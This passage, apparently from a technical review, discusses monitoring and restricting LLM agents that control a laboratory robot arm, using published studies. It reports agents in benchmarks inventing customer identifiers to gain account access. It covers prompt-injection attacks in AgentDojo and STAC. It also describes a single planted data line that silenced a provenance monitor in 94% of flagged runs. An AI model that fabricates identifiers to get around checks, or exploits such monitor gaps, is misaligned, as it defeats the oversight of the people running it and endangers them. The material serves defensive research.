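The monitor updates once per event, so a sequence of nine events takes nine updates, no matter how many other sequences the agent could have produced. If the monitor receives every edit and every motion, and can block a motion before it starts, the rule holds in all 10⁹⁹ sequences even though no one has examined them.

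The computation is also small in practice. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured MonPoly, an established monitor for rules of this kind. It processed at least 52,000 events a second and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory. At that speed, it could process the 120,000 motor commands of a ten-minute run in under three seconds.

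### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that only watches a run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties, because it must decide based on the finite sequence of steps so far. It therefore cannot enforce requirements such as "Dana eventually receives her results".

The monitor also cannot check rules that compare several runs. For example, the laboratory might require that the agent's emails to outsiders not depend on a confidential file's contents. Detecting a violation would require knowing what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and the log of one run does not contain that.

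Deadlines are harder to enforce. "The hotplate is off within ten minutes of being switched on" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect the violation as soon as the ten minutes are up, but stopping the agent then leaves the plate on. The monitor needs to be able to switch the plate off itself or make the agent do it. *RoboSafe* handles such cases with rules that specify a triggering action, a required response and a maximum number of steps between them. If the response is missing when it is due, the monitor inserts it into the agent's plan, and the agent then resumes its task. A vision-language model generates these rules from the user's instruction at the start, so the monitor cannot enforce a rule that the model did not generate.

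A monitor does not have access to the agent's future actions. When the agent opens a vial of solvent, the log does not show whether it will close the vial again. The monitor can either forbid opening vials, which makes the agent useless for the job, or allow it and wait to see whether the agent closes the vial.

Free text causes a different problem, because a structural rule can check who receives a message, what is attached and which words it contains, but not whether the message is true or what the reader will do next. In the log above, the message to the chemist had no effect on c. The monitor would have recorded the same type of event if the agent had written "the arm has finished, you can take the vials" while the arm was still moving. Kekatos and colleagues tested general rules about risky actions on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels. The rules fired on 23.6% of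 the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. The difference was small because most of the unsafe records were harmful through what the text said.

A language model can judge the meaning of a message, but it sometimes makes mistakes. In some cases, an engineer can avoid relying on that judgment by basing the rule on a physical fact. For example, a robot arm that stops whenever a sensor detects a person within reach protects a chemist whatever message she received.

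### Rules for one action at a time

Many monitors for agents mainly check the action that the agent is about to take. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing rules for these checks. Each rule names a trigger event, a condition, and a response if the condition is true. For the laboratory, the trigger could be a call to `send_email`, the condition an address outside the laboratory, and the response a request for the chemist's confirmation. A rule can also make the agent re-examine its own action. The system covers household robots, self-driving cars and agents that run code.

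Such a rule is easy to read and test. It would have caught an email to the wrong address, but a rule about `pour` that checks only the call would have allowed the pour at 9:00:34, because the call contains no reference to the edited file. An engineer can add a stored flag for the file, and AgentSpec supports some rules that use history. Kekatos and colleagues argue for temporal logic because without it engineers have to rewrite this bookkeeping for every application, in code that is hard to inspect.

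How much AgentSpec protects an agent depends on its rules. In the repeated airline tests described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well with AgentSpec as with Soteria.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues used recorded runs from existing benchmarks rather than running agents themselves. They converted the tool calls into events and fed these to MonPoly. Their main source, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in emails, web pages and other content can take over an agent with banking, travel, messaging or office tools. They also replayed the 483 STAC chains, in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one.

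Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires approval before one kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rules flagged the final, harmful call in 71.8% of the STAC chains. For GPT-4o agents without a defence, they flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues consider this good enough for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

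In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also fired in 79.2% of the harmless runs, because bank customers ask for transfers too.

A warning helps most if it comes before the harmful call:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

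An alarm at the harmful call is still in time if the monitor checks each call before the software runs it. The early alarms on AgentDojo usually came only one call before the harmful one. Some of them were probably luck, because the rules also flag risky actions in the user's own task. The STAC figures are lower because the harm in each chain comes at the last step.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

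The rules were meant to distinguish approved deletions from unapproved ones, but they could not do so in AgentDojo because none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an approval. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so no one can approve an action during the run. Every risky action therefore counted as unapproved, and a list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts as the temporal logic.

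STAC has several user messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. τ-bench's customer-service policies require the agent to ask before changing data, and in 52.5% of 1,980 runs the user gave permission before the agent changed any. The rules could separate approved from unapproved actions in such runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks to detect.

None of the three attack and safety collections recorded the time of each event, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test a rule such as "the agent may export data only within 24 hours of consent". They wrote their own short logs instead, and MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. These tests confirm that the rule works as written, but they don't measure how many real attacks it would stop.

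Converting tool names to events also caused errors. The program recognised approvals by parts of words, such as "ack" for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Whenever an agent invited someone to the messaging service Slack, the monitor therefore recorded an approval and did not flag the actions that followed. Correcting this and a related mistake raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. A laboratory could make the same mistake if its monitor relied on function names and counted `confirm_position` as confirmation of a human decision.

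### Where a value came from

Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms with a rule about the origin of data, which allows a transfer only to someone who has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's records. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer raised an alarm in 44.0% of harmless runs, and the data-origin rule lowered this to 24.0%. Detection of attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell for 20 of the 22 models in the collection and rose for none.

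The laboratory could likewise require that every address the agent writes to come from the staff directory and every volume it pours come from the protocol. The monitor then relies on its record of where each value came from, and an attacker may be able to write to that record. When the researchers added one line to the material the agent had read, formatted like an entry in the bank's data and naming the attacker's account, the alarm disappeared in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. For a similar rule about email recipients, it disappeared in 99%.

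They then changed the rule so that a value counts as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent made itself. The planted line no longer had any effect, and the detection and false-alarm rates did not change. The two versions of the rule give identical results on runs without this attack, so ordinary testing would not reveal which one the laboratory had installed.

The stricter rule still does not verify the value that the lookup returns. If someone has altered the protocol file, the agent can look up a dangerous volume in the proper way, and the monitor will accept it.

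### Predicting a violation

In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) try to compensate for a monitor's inability to see what comes next. Their monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, as in the bench's state abstraction. It counts how often each state led to each other state in recorded runs, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. During a run, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will stay out of unsafe states from then on, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

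Suppose that in earlier laboratory runs, whenever the hotplate was on, the next step left the situation unchanged 70% of the time. In 24% of cases the agent switched the plate off, and in 6% it began another task and left the plate on, which the laboratory counts as unsafe. The chance that the plate ends up unattended before the agent switches it off is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 20%.

The agent therefore has an 80% chance of staying safe during this use of the plate. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene as soon as the plate was on, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not.

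Wang and Wei tested the method on a simulated self-driving car whose software combines neural networks with hand-written logic and does not use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand, but the warning time depended on the threshold. At 0.3, the alarm came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms in the safe runs. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, but alarms at that threshold were uninformative because every safe run also triggered one.

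The probabilities are rough because the researchers used only 30 recorded runs per scenario. By their own analysis, keeping the error in the driving estimate below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. Like any state abstraction, the list of facts can also omit something important, such as how long the plate has been on. Frequencies from ordinary runs may also no longer apply once the agent has read an attacker's email.

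Speed is less of a problem because the monitor can calculate the probabilities in advance. Looking them up took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states, compared with 430 milliseconds per decision to calculate them.

### After a blocked action

Blocking a harmful action does not complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both blocking and task completion in 2,970 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored runs, the same model served as both agent and verifier, with a different prompt for each role. The verifier could reject a proposed action and give a reason, and the agent could then try again.

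The most quoted result is that the verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. That figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the company's rules in its prompt:

| Model and tasks | Completed, without / with verifier | Completed without a violation, without / with verifier |
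|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% |

The share of tasks completed safely was already close to zero without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures, but it did not raise them much either. The verifier clearly increased computation, with monitored agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

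Most violations on the retail tasks were invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. The verifier would probably have allowed the same call, because its prompt instructed it to approve every search for a customer's identity. This exemption would explain how a verifier could block 94.1% of forbidden actions while nearly every run still contained a violation. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier lookup, much like the stricter rule about payees.

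Agents in the study also rarely recovered from a rejection. Runs in which the verifier rejected something and no tool error occurred succeeded 18.7% of the time. But runs with neither a rejection nor an error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, so the agents failed at most tasks even without a rejection.

These results may not hold for monitoring in general. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication. Larger models may respond better to a rejection, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of its retail tasks within the rules when it used Soteria.

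How the monitor responds to a danger also matters. Wang and Wei compared two responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either ended the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt, with the rule at risk and the reason for the prediction, and let the agent choose again:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
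| End the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to half as many unsafe outcomes as ending runs at a threshold of 0.3, and about as many completed tasks. Ending runs at 0.9 was safest, but in at least 87% of those runs the agent caused no harm and didn't finish the task. The laboratory might accept that many unfinished tasks when the agent handles a toxic solvent, but prefer warnings when it handles water. A warning is only advice, though, and the agent was still unsafe in one run out of seven.

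Elkoussy and Perez found a similar pattern with seven models on artificial tasks that require tool calls in a certain order. When the monitor blocked a call and explained why, five of the models followed the procedure better than they did without a monitor. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule gave the worst compliance for four of the seven, since the agent had no chance to correct itself. Their warning setting let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged, which would be unacceptable for a `pour`.

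### How false alarms accumulate

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions in advance, notes that a verifier that refuses everything is safe but useless. The paper accepts some unnecessary refusals because an agent can recover from them, but not from a harmful action that has already happened. That is reasonable for a shell command, but less so when the monitor makes thousands of checks, because even a rare error then happens often.

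Suppose a monitor wrongly objects to one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 checks is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Three thousand checks might cover a hundred runs of the laboratory's tool calls, but only 15 seconds of movement at 200 motor commands a second. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 3,000 checks below 1%, the false-alarm rate per check has to be about 3 in a million.

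In practice, a monitor's errors are correlated, because two consecutive camera images are almost the same and a monitor that misreads one probably misreads the next. False alarms therefore come in clusters. Fewer runs contain a false alarm than if the errors were independent, but each cluster may stop the arm for several seconds.

As with the judges of finished runs, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If each check wrongly raises an alarm 0.1% of the time and a run has 30 checks, about 3% of harmless runs produce an alarm. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful run, only about one alarm in 31 is real. A chemist who has to confirm every alarm is likely to start pressing "approve" without reading.

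The rule about the configuration file is exact and gives no random false alarms of this kind, because c is either right or wrong for a reason an engineer can find. Laboratories can therefore use exact rules to block actions automatically and save learned scores, such as those from the motion failure detectors, for slowing the arm down or asking for a second look.

### One log for three channels

The rule about the configuration file works only if the edit and the pour appear in the same log, in the right order. In many laboratories, the file server, the mail program and the robot's controller keep separate logs with separate clocks. Suppose the arm starts to move at 9:00:25 and the agent edits the file at 9:00:26. If the robot's clock is two seconds fast, the combined log places the motion at 9:00:27, after the edit, and the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If the clock is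 slow, the monitor can miss a real violation.

The simplest remedy is to send every action through one monitoring program that numbers it before passing it on, since a monitor has no effect on actions that bypass it. The robot's controller cannot wait for that program 200 times a second, but it can report the start and end of each movement, any contact and any stop. When the agent runs a script that moves 96 vials, each of these events needs its own log entry. The motion functions have to write the entries, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out.

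Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each entry. For a pour in the laboratory, they could look like this:

| Purpose | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When and by whom | timestamp, session, actor | 9:00:55, run 212, coding agent |
| What happened | tool, action, object, recipient | arm, pour, vial 3, flask 1 |
| On what basis | source, trust domain, approval | protocol file, laboratory data, approval 17 |
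| Effect | state before, state after | flask empty, flask holds 20 ml |

The software has most of this information when it carries out the call, so recording it adds little overhead. The approval field stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve actions, as in AgentDojo. The state after a physical action has to come from a measurement, not from the request.

Finally, the engineer has to decide, for each tool, the last moment at which the monitor can block a call. A pour is harmless while the arm carries the closed vial to the flask, so the monitor has to finish its check before the vial tilts. Checking only at the start of the call would miss an edit to the configuration file made while the arm is moving to the flask.

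The laboratory can change how some actions work to give the monitor more time to judge them. The mail program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a deleted file can go to a folder that the agent cannot empty. The monitor can then cancel the message or restore the file if a later event shows that the action was part of something harmful. Pouring a liquid cannot be reversed in this way, so a rule about pouring needs all of its evidence beforehand.

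## Reducing the actions an agent can take

A monitor has to check each pour before the vial tilts, but it doesn't have to check actions that the laboratory has removed. In the earlier example, the agent had a five-in-a-million chance at each step of emailing confidential results to the wrong address. If the mail tool accepts only approved addresses, the chance of an email to any other address is zero, even after the agent has read an attacker's message. A smaller set of actions also leaves fewer cases to test or prove safe. However, removing actions also prevents the agent from doing some useful work.

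### From 2,000 actions to 40

Suppose the laboratory replaces the 2,000 actions with five tools and four motion skills:

| Tool or skill | Permitted arguments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | inbox, protocols, results, staff directory | 4 |
| `photograph` | rack, mixing area, hotplate, waste container | 4 |
| `set_hotplate` | off, 40 °C, 60 °C, 80 °C | 4 |
| `save_results` | measurements, observations, errors, summary | 4 |
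| `send_results` | four approved recipients | 4 |
| `move_to`, `pick`, `place`, `pour` | rack, scale, mixing area, hotplate, waste container | 20 |

Some of these arguments stand for a class of values. For example, `read` can open any protocol in the folder, but the checker counts this as one action. That is sound only if the checker's verdict holds for every protocol there.

Preparing one sample takes eight steps: the agent reads the inbox and the protocol, photographs the rack, picks up a vial, pours from it, puts it back, and saves and sends the results. An agent with 40 available actions has 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible ten-step sequences, compared with about 10³³ for an agent with 2,000. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would still need about four months to check all 10¹⁶.

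Checking each action in each state is much faster. With the same twelve facts about the bench, there are 4,096 × 40 = 163,840 state-action pairs, which take under three minutes to check at a thousand a second. The number of pairs is proportional to the number of actions, so it falls only fiftyfold, but the reduction lets the laboratory describe the bench in more detail. Adding five more facts, such as whether the hotplate is hot, gives about 5.2 million pairs, still fewer than the original eight million.

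### Which harmful combinations remain

Some of the combinations described earlier are now impossible, but others consist entirely of actions that the laboratory needs:

| Harmful combination | Still possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm's speed cap, then pour | No | No tool writes to `robot_config.yaml` |
| Press Enter with the gripper to install malicious software | No | The keyboard is outside all five zones |
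| Delete the last copy of the results | No | No tool deletes files, and `save_results` always creates a new one |
| Pour bleach and ammonia into the same flask | Yes | The agent may pour both in the mixing area |
| Heat an empty vessel | Yes | The agent may put a vessel on the hotplate and switch it on |
| Record measurements under the wrong name | Yes | The arm can still swap two vials |
| Follow a protocol meant for someone else | Yes | The agent may open every protocol |

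In ArmedAgent, Sun and Zhang describe a household version of the empty vessel example, in which a user asks the agent to switch on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. Removing the switch would prevent the harm but also make cooking impossible, so the heating rule from the earlier proofs is a better remedy. That rule is easier to verify when only 40 actions can affect it.

The count also excludes what the agent writes to the chemist in its chat window. The agent can still tell her that the arm has finished while the arm is moving. A lamp that the arm's controller switches on during every movement would give her a more reliable signal.

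### Permission lists and typed arguments

A permission list names the tools an agent may use for a particular task. The software that receives the calls has to enforce the list, because leaving a tool out of the model's prompt does not stop the model from calling it. Tool retrieval, which selects a few relevant tool descriptions from a large collection, is therefore not a permission system. Xu and colleagues describe one such method, MCP-Zero, which lets the agent request more tool descriptions when it needs them.

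The laboratory should choose the agent's list of tools before the agent opens any email. If the agent could add tools after reading email, an attacker could send a message persuading it to add a dangerous one. For the same reason, later additions have to be approved by a person or allowed by a fixed rule.

Typed arguments limit what each permitted tool can do. An ordinary `send_email` tool accepts any address and any text, whereas `send_results` accepts one of four recipients and inserts saved measurements into a standard message. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control many robot arms, every motion command must include a speed and an acceleration, and the tool accepts only values within the real arm's limits. Type checks don't catch a permitted value that is wrong, so the agent can still send Dana's results to another approved recipient.

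Restricting an agent's actions creates extra work for people. Someone has to approve a fifth recipient or a new hotplate temperature, and the agent has to wait for that approval. Zhu and Cai accept this drawback and recommend widening an agent's permissions only where there is evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them. In their view, a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures behind interlocks may be more trustworthy than an apparently harmless agent with unrestricted network access.

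### Blocking forbidden calls while the model writes them

A fixed list permits or forbids an action for the whole run. Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, can permit the same action at one moment and forbid it at another. Its rules refer to the calls made so far and to facts in the tools' own records. A laboratory could write

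Before(send_results(sample = s), True, save_results(sample = r), r = s),

which means that the agent may send the results for a sample only after it has saved results for the same sample. "True" makes the rule apply to every sample.

With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time.
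2. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts and adds the call to the record of the run.
4. The solver Z3 determines whether the run could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. If it could, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again, with a penalty on the choice that failed.

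The call may run if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, where τ is the record including the new call and Ψ is the set of rules. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result.

Companies that sell access to closed models do not disclose the probability of every token. Agent-C therefore lets GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a whole call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it before it reaches the tool and prompts the model again.

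Kamath and colleagues tested the system on airline and retail customer service. The table gives the results for ordinary requests:

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, without / with Agent-C | Completed within the rules, without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
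| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |

Overall, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include 34 tasks in which a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break a rule. On the 165 ordinary tasks, both models already followed the rules about 86% of the time.

As with Soteria, the 100% mainly confirms that the software enforces the researchers' own rules. It doesn't measure task completion, and the agents failed more than half of the airline tasks. In one comparison on those tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 35.8% with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec, a simpler guard that let it break rules in about a fifth of the tasks. Without either guard, it completed 17.3%.

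Correcting a tool call while the model writes it worked better than prompting the model again. With correction, the small Qwen3-8B model completed 42.1% of retail tasks and 39.3% of airline tasks, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% when it was prompted again. However, Agent-C's checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the tools' state, but in a laboratory, a chemist may swap two vials between the check and the pour. The guarantee also covers only runs that end in an approved way. If a rule requires the agent to switch off the hotplate after using it, Agent-C lets the agent switch it on, because a later call could still satisfy the rule. If the model then stops without making that call, Agent-C records an error, but the hotplate stays on.

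### Motion skills instead of free movement

Some robot interfaces let the agent choose any position. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that control robots, includes a function that accepts any seven joint angles for an arm. A library of fixed skills instead limits the agent to a short list of movements that engineers have written and tested.

With four skills in five zones, the laboratory has 20 movements to test. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs of each movement without a failure, or 60,000 runs in total. At 30 seconds per run, one robot needs about three weeks, compared with almost three years for the original 1,000 motions. The tests still have to vary the vial, the amount of liquid and the objects nearby, because a skill that works with a full vial may knock over an empty one.

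A skill library also makes it harder to adapt to new objects. A programmer usually measures an object once and writes the measurements into a function such as `pick`. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) points out that new objects then require new measurements and new code. Using a wider vial could mean repeating part of the three weeks of tests.

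### Limits on speed, force and workspace

Talwar and colleagues chose a looser restriction. Their agent writes its own programs for a real robot arm, but all movement requests pass through a separate service that the agent cannot modify. The service caps the arm's speed and the gripper's force. If a program requests a position outside a fixed box, the service moves the target back into the box.

Moving an out-of-bounds target into the permitted box can itself be harmful. If a flask stands just outside the box, the arm might pour the liquid onto the bench beside it. The robots in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) instead reject any command that breaks a workspace or joint limit, and they move only while a human operator has enabled motion. The service in Talwar and colleagues' system starts with the motors locked, but the agent can unlock them using one of its nine available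 operations.

The box also offers limited protection because the service checks only the point between the gripper's fingertips. In two trials, the agent rotated the gripper by 90 degrees in mid-air. That point stayed inside the box while the body of the gripper swung toward the arm in one trial and into the table in the other. An operator stopped the first movement, and the arm's protective stop ended the second. Across all 45 trials, the arm triggered seven protective stops.

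How fast an arm can move also depends on how its speed limit is defined. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes a default limit of 3 centimetres per second along each of three axes. An arm moving along all three at once can reach 3 × √3, or about 5.2, centimetres per second. For one of its arms, the paper lists a limit of 0.6 radians per second for each joint. At that limit, a gripper 50 centimetres from a turning joint moves at 30 centimetres per second, and other joints can add to that speed. Individual runs can override the default limits, so a laboratory would have to keep the agent from changing them.

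Hardware limits are harder to override. An engineer can fit a mechanical stop that blocks a joint, or choose a gripper that is too weak to crush a hand. A separate safety controller with its own password can cut the motor power when the arm moves too fast. None of these depends on a file the agent can write. But they apply to every task, so a gripper too weak to injure someone may also be too weak to open a tight cap.

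### Protecting what the arm relies on

The engineer has to protect the files and programs that enforce software limits. In the reduced set, no tool writes to `robot_config.yaml`, so the agent cannot follow an emailed instruction to change a joint limit. If the agent runs its own code, removing the tool isn't enough. The code has to run under an account without permission to change the file and must not be able to send commands directly to the robot's controller.

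The laboratory has to protect more than the configuration file. Sun and Zhang point out that many robot arms run on open-source software, so an attacker could distribute a driver that supposedly improves performance. The driver could return hidden instructions along with the arm's position, or a forged manufacturer's update could contain them in its notes. The laboratory therefore has to prevent the agent from installing drivers, as well as from editing the skill functions, the monitor's rules and the list of approved recipients.

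Talwar and colleagues also give the agent a fresh copy of its working folder for each new task, so a harmful script left over from one task cannot affect the next. But the agent also loses useful work. When they resumed 17 successful sessions and asked for the same task with the objects rearranged, the agent needed about half as many tool calls. A laboratory could have a person review such scripts and save the good ones in the protected library.

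Write protection makes legitimate changes slower. After someone fits a new gripper, the agent cannot update the gripper's range, so an engineer has to make the change and repeat any proof that relied on the old values.

### What standards and EU law require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets reliability requirements for safety functions, including emergency stops and any speed or position limits that protect people. An ordinary configuration file would not normally meet these requirements. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

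The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and requires machines to record changes to that software or its configuration. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need an independent assessment.

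The regulation allows software to perform a safety function if it is reliable enough, so not every limit has to be mechanical. It excludes machines specially built for research and intended for temporary use in laboratories, but that exclusion would not normally cover a standard commercial arm.

### Smaller tool sets and accuracy

Removing tools can make an agent more accurate as well as safer. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that as the number of tools grew, models more often chose the wrong tool or wrote invalid arguments. The share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. With 120 tools, one model took more than 100 seconds to produce a call. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites other studies in which accuracy fell as tool collections grew or as developers added tools with similar meanings.

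But a larger set of tools does not always reduce accuracy. *ToolDreamer* (2025) added irrelevant tools to each request, up to a total of 128. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 each performed about the same at every size they could handle. Qwen3 could not fit the descriptions of more than 50 tools, and GPT-4.1's provider allowed no more than 128.

The effect also depends on the model. *InData* (2025) compared giving models all 100 data-analysis tools with giving them only the tools in each question's verified solution. With the reduced set, the small model xLAM-1B improved from 11.1% to 42.8% on easy questions, but large models did better with all 100 tools. The large models' result resembles the earlier MCPVerse result, where a model completed more tasks with over 220 tools than with the minimum.

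When a laboratory removes tools, the choice of tools matters as much as the number. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave agents 25 software-monitoring tasks with access to system logs, a messaging service and a project planner. When the researchers removed the messaging service and the planner, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nine tasks instead of eight. Removing the logs as well noticeably reduced accuracy. A laboratory can run the same kind of comparison on its own tasks before it removes a tool.

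### The case for general tools

The strongest objection to a short list of actions is that agents are useful largely because they can do things nobody listed. Talwar and colleagues gave their agent written procedures for one example of each of three children's games, then asked it to handle cups, blocks and rings with other colours, sizes or shapes. It wrote its own programs to find and measure the objects, and succeeded without help in 30 of 45 trials. The 20 movements in the reduced laboratory do not allow that kind of adaptation. The researchers did not repeat the tasks with a fixed skill library, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a library would reduce the success rate.

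In *Thinking Is Not Enough*, Mayorquín Posadas and Vega (2026) argue for expanding the set of actions instead. Their method lets an agent combine basic actions into new ones and add them to the set. They tested it in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. The agent had to maximise the number of live cells after 300 rounds, and it did better with the added actions. The simulation had no hidden facts and no way to cause harm, so the result is little evidence on whether a laboratory should allow the same expansion.

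Their theory also shows why a short list may restrict very little. They call a set of basic actions B complete if, for every possible action a, there is a sequence in B with

comp(b₁, …, bₖ) = a,

where comp combines the sequence into one action. On a computer, they suggest, clicking, typing and scrolling come close to a complete set. An agent with only those three actions could edit the configuration file, send any email and install a driver. The laboratory's 40 actions are much safer because no sequence of them does any of these things.

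Adding an unrestricted shell as the forty-first action would remove most of that protection. Counted as one action, the shell would increase the number of actions by 2.5%, but a shell command could change any file or setting the computer can reach. The checker would have to assume that one command might take the laboratory from any of its 4,096 states to almost any other, so almost every rule that depends on files, email or the arm's settings would fail.

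Having an agent write code can also reduce the actions it can take, depending on what the code can access. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gives agents a single tool, `run_code`, that combines calculations, camera images and robot actions in a Python program. The laboratory could offer a similar tool but run the programs on an isolated computer without access to the network or the robot's driver. The programs could calculate and loop freely, but they could affect the laboratory only by calling the same 40 actions, each with its usual checks.

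The agent could then write one program that processes 96 vials, and the checker would still have only 163,840 pairs to examine. The agent could also analyse an unfamiliar measurement or work out a better order for the pours. But if a vial broke, the agent could not wipe up the liquid, because it can only pick, place, pour and move between the five zones. Someone would have to clean the bench or add and test a wiping skill.
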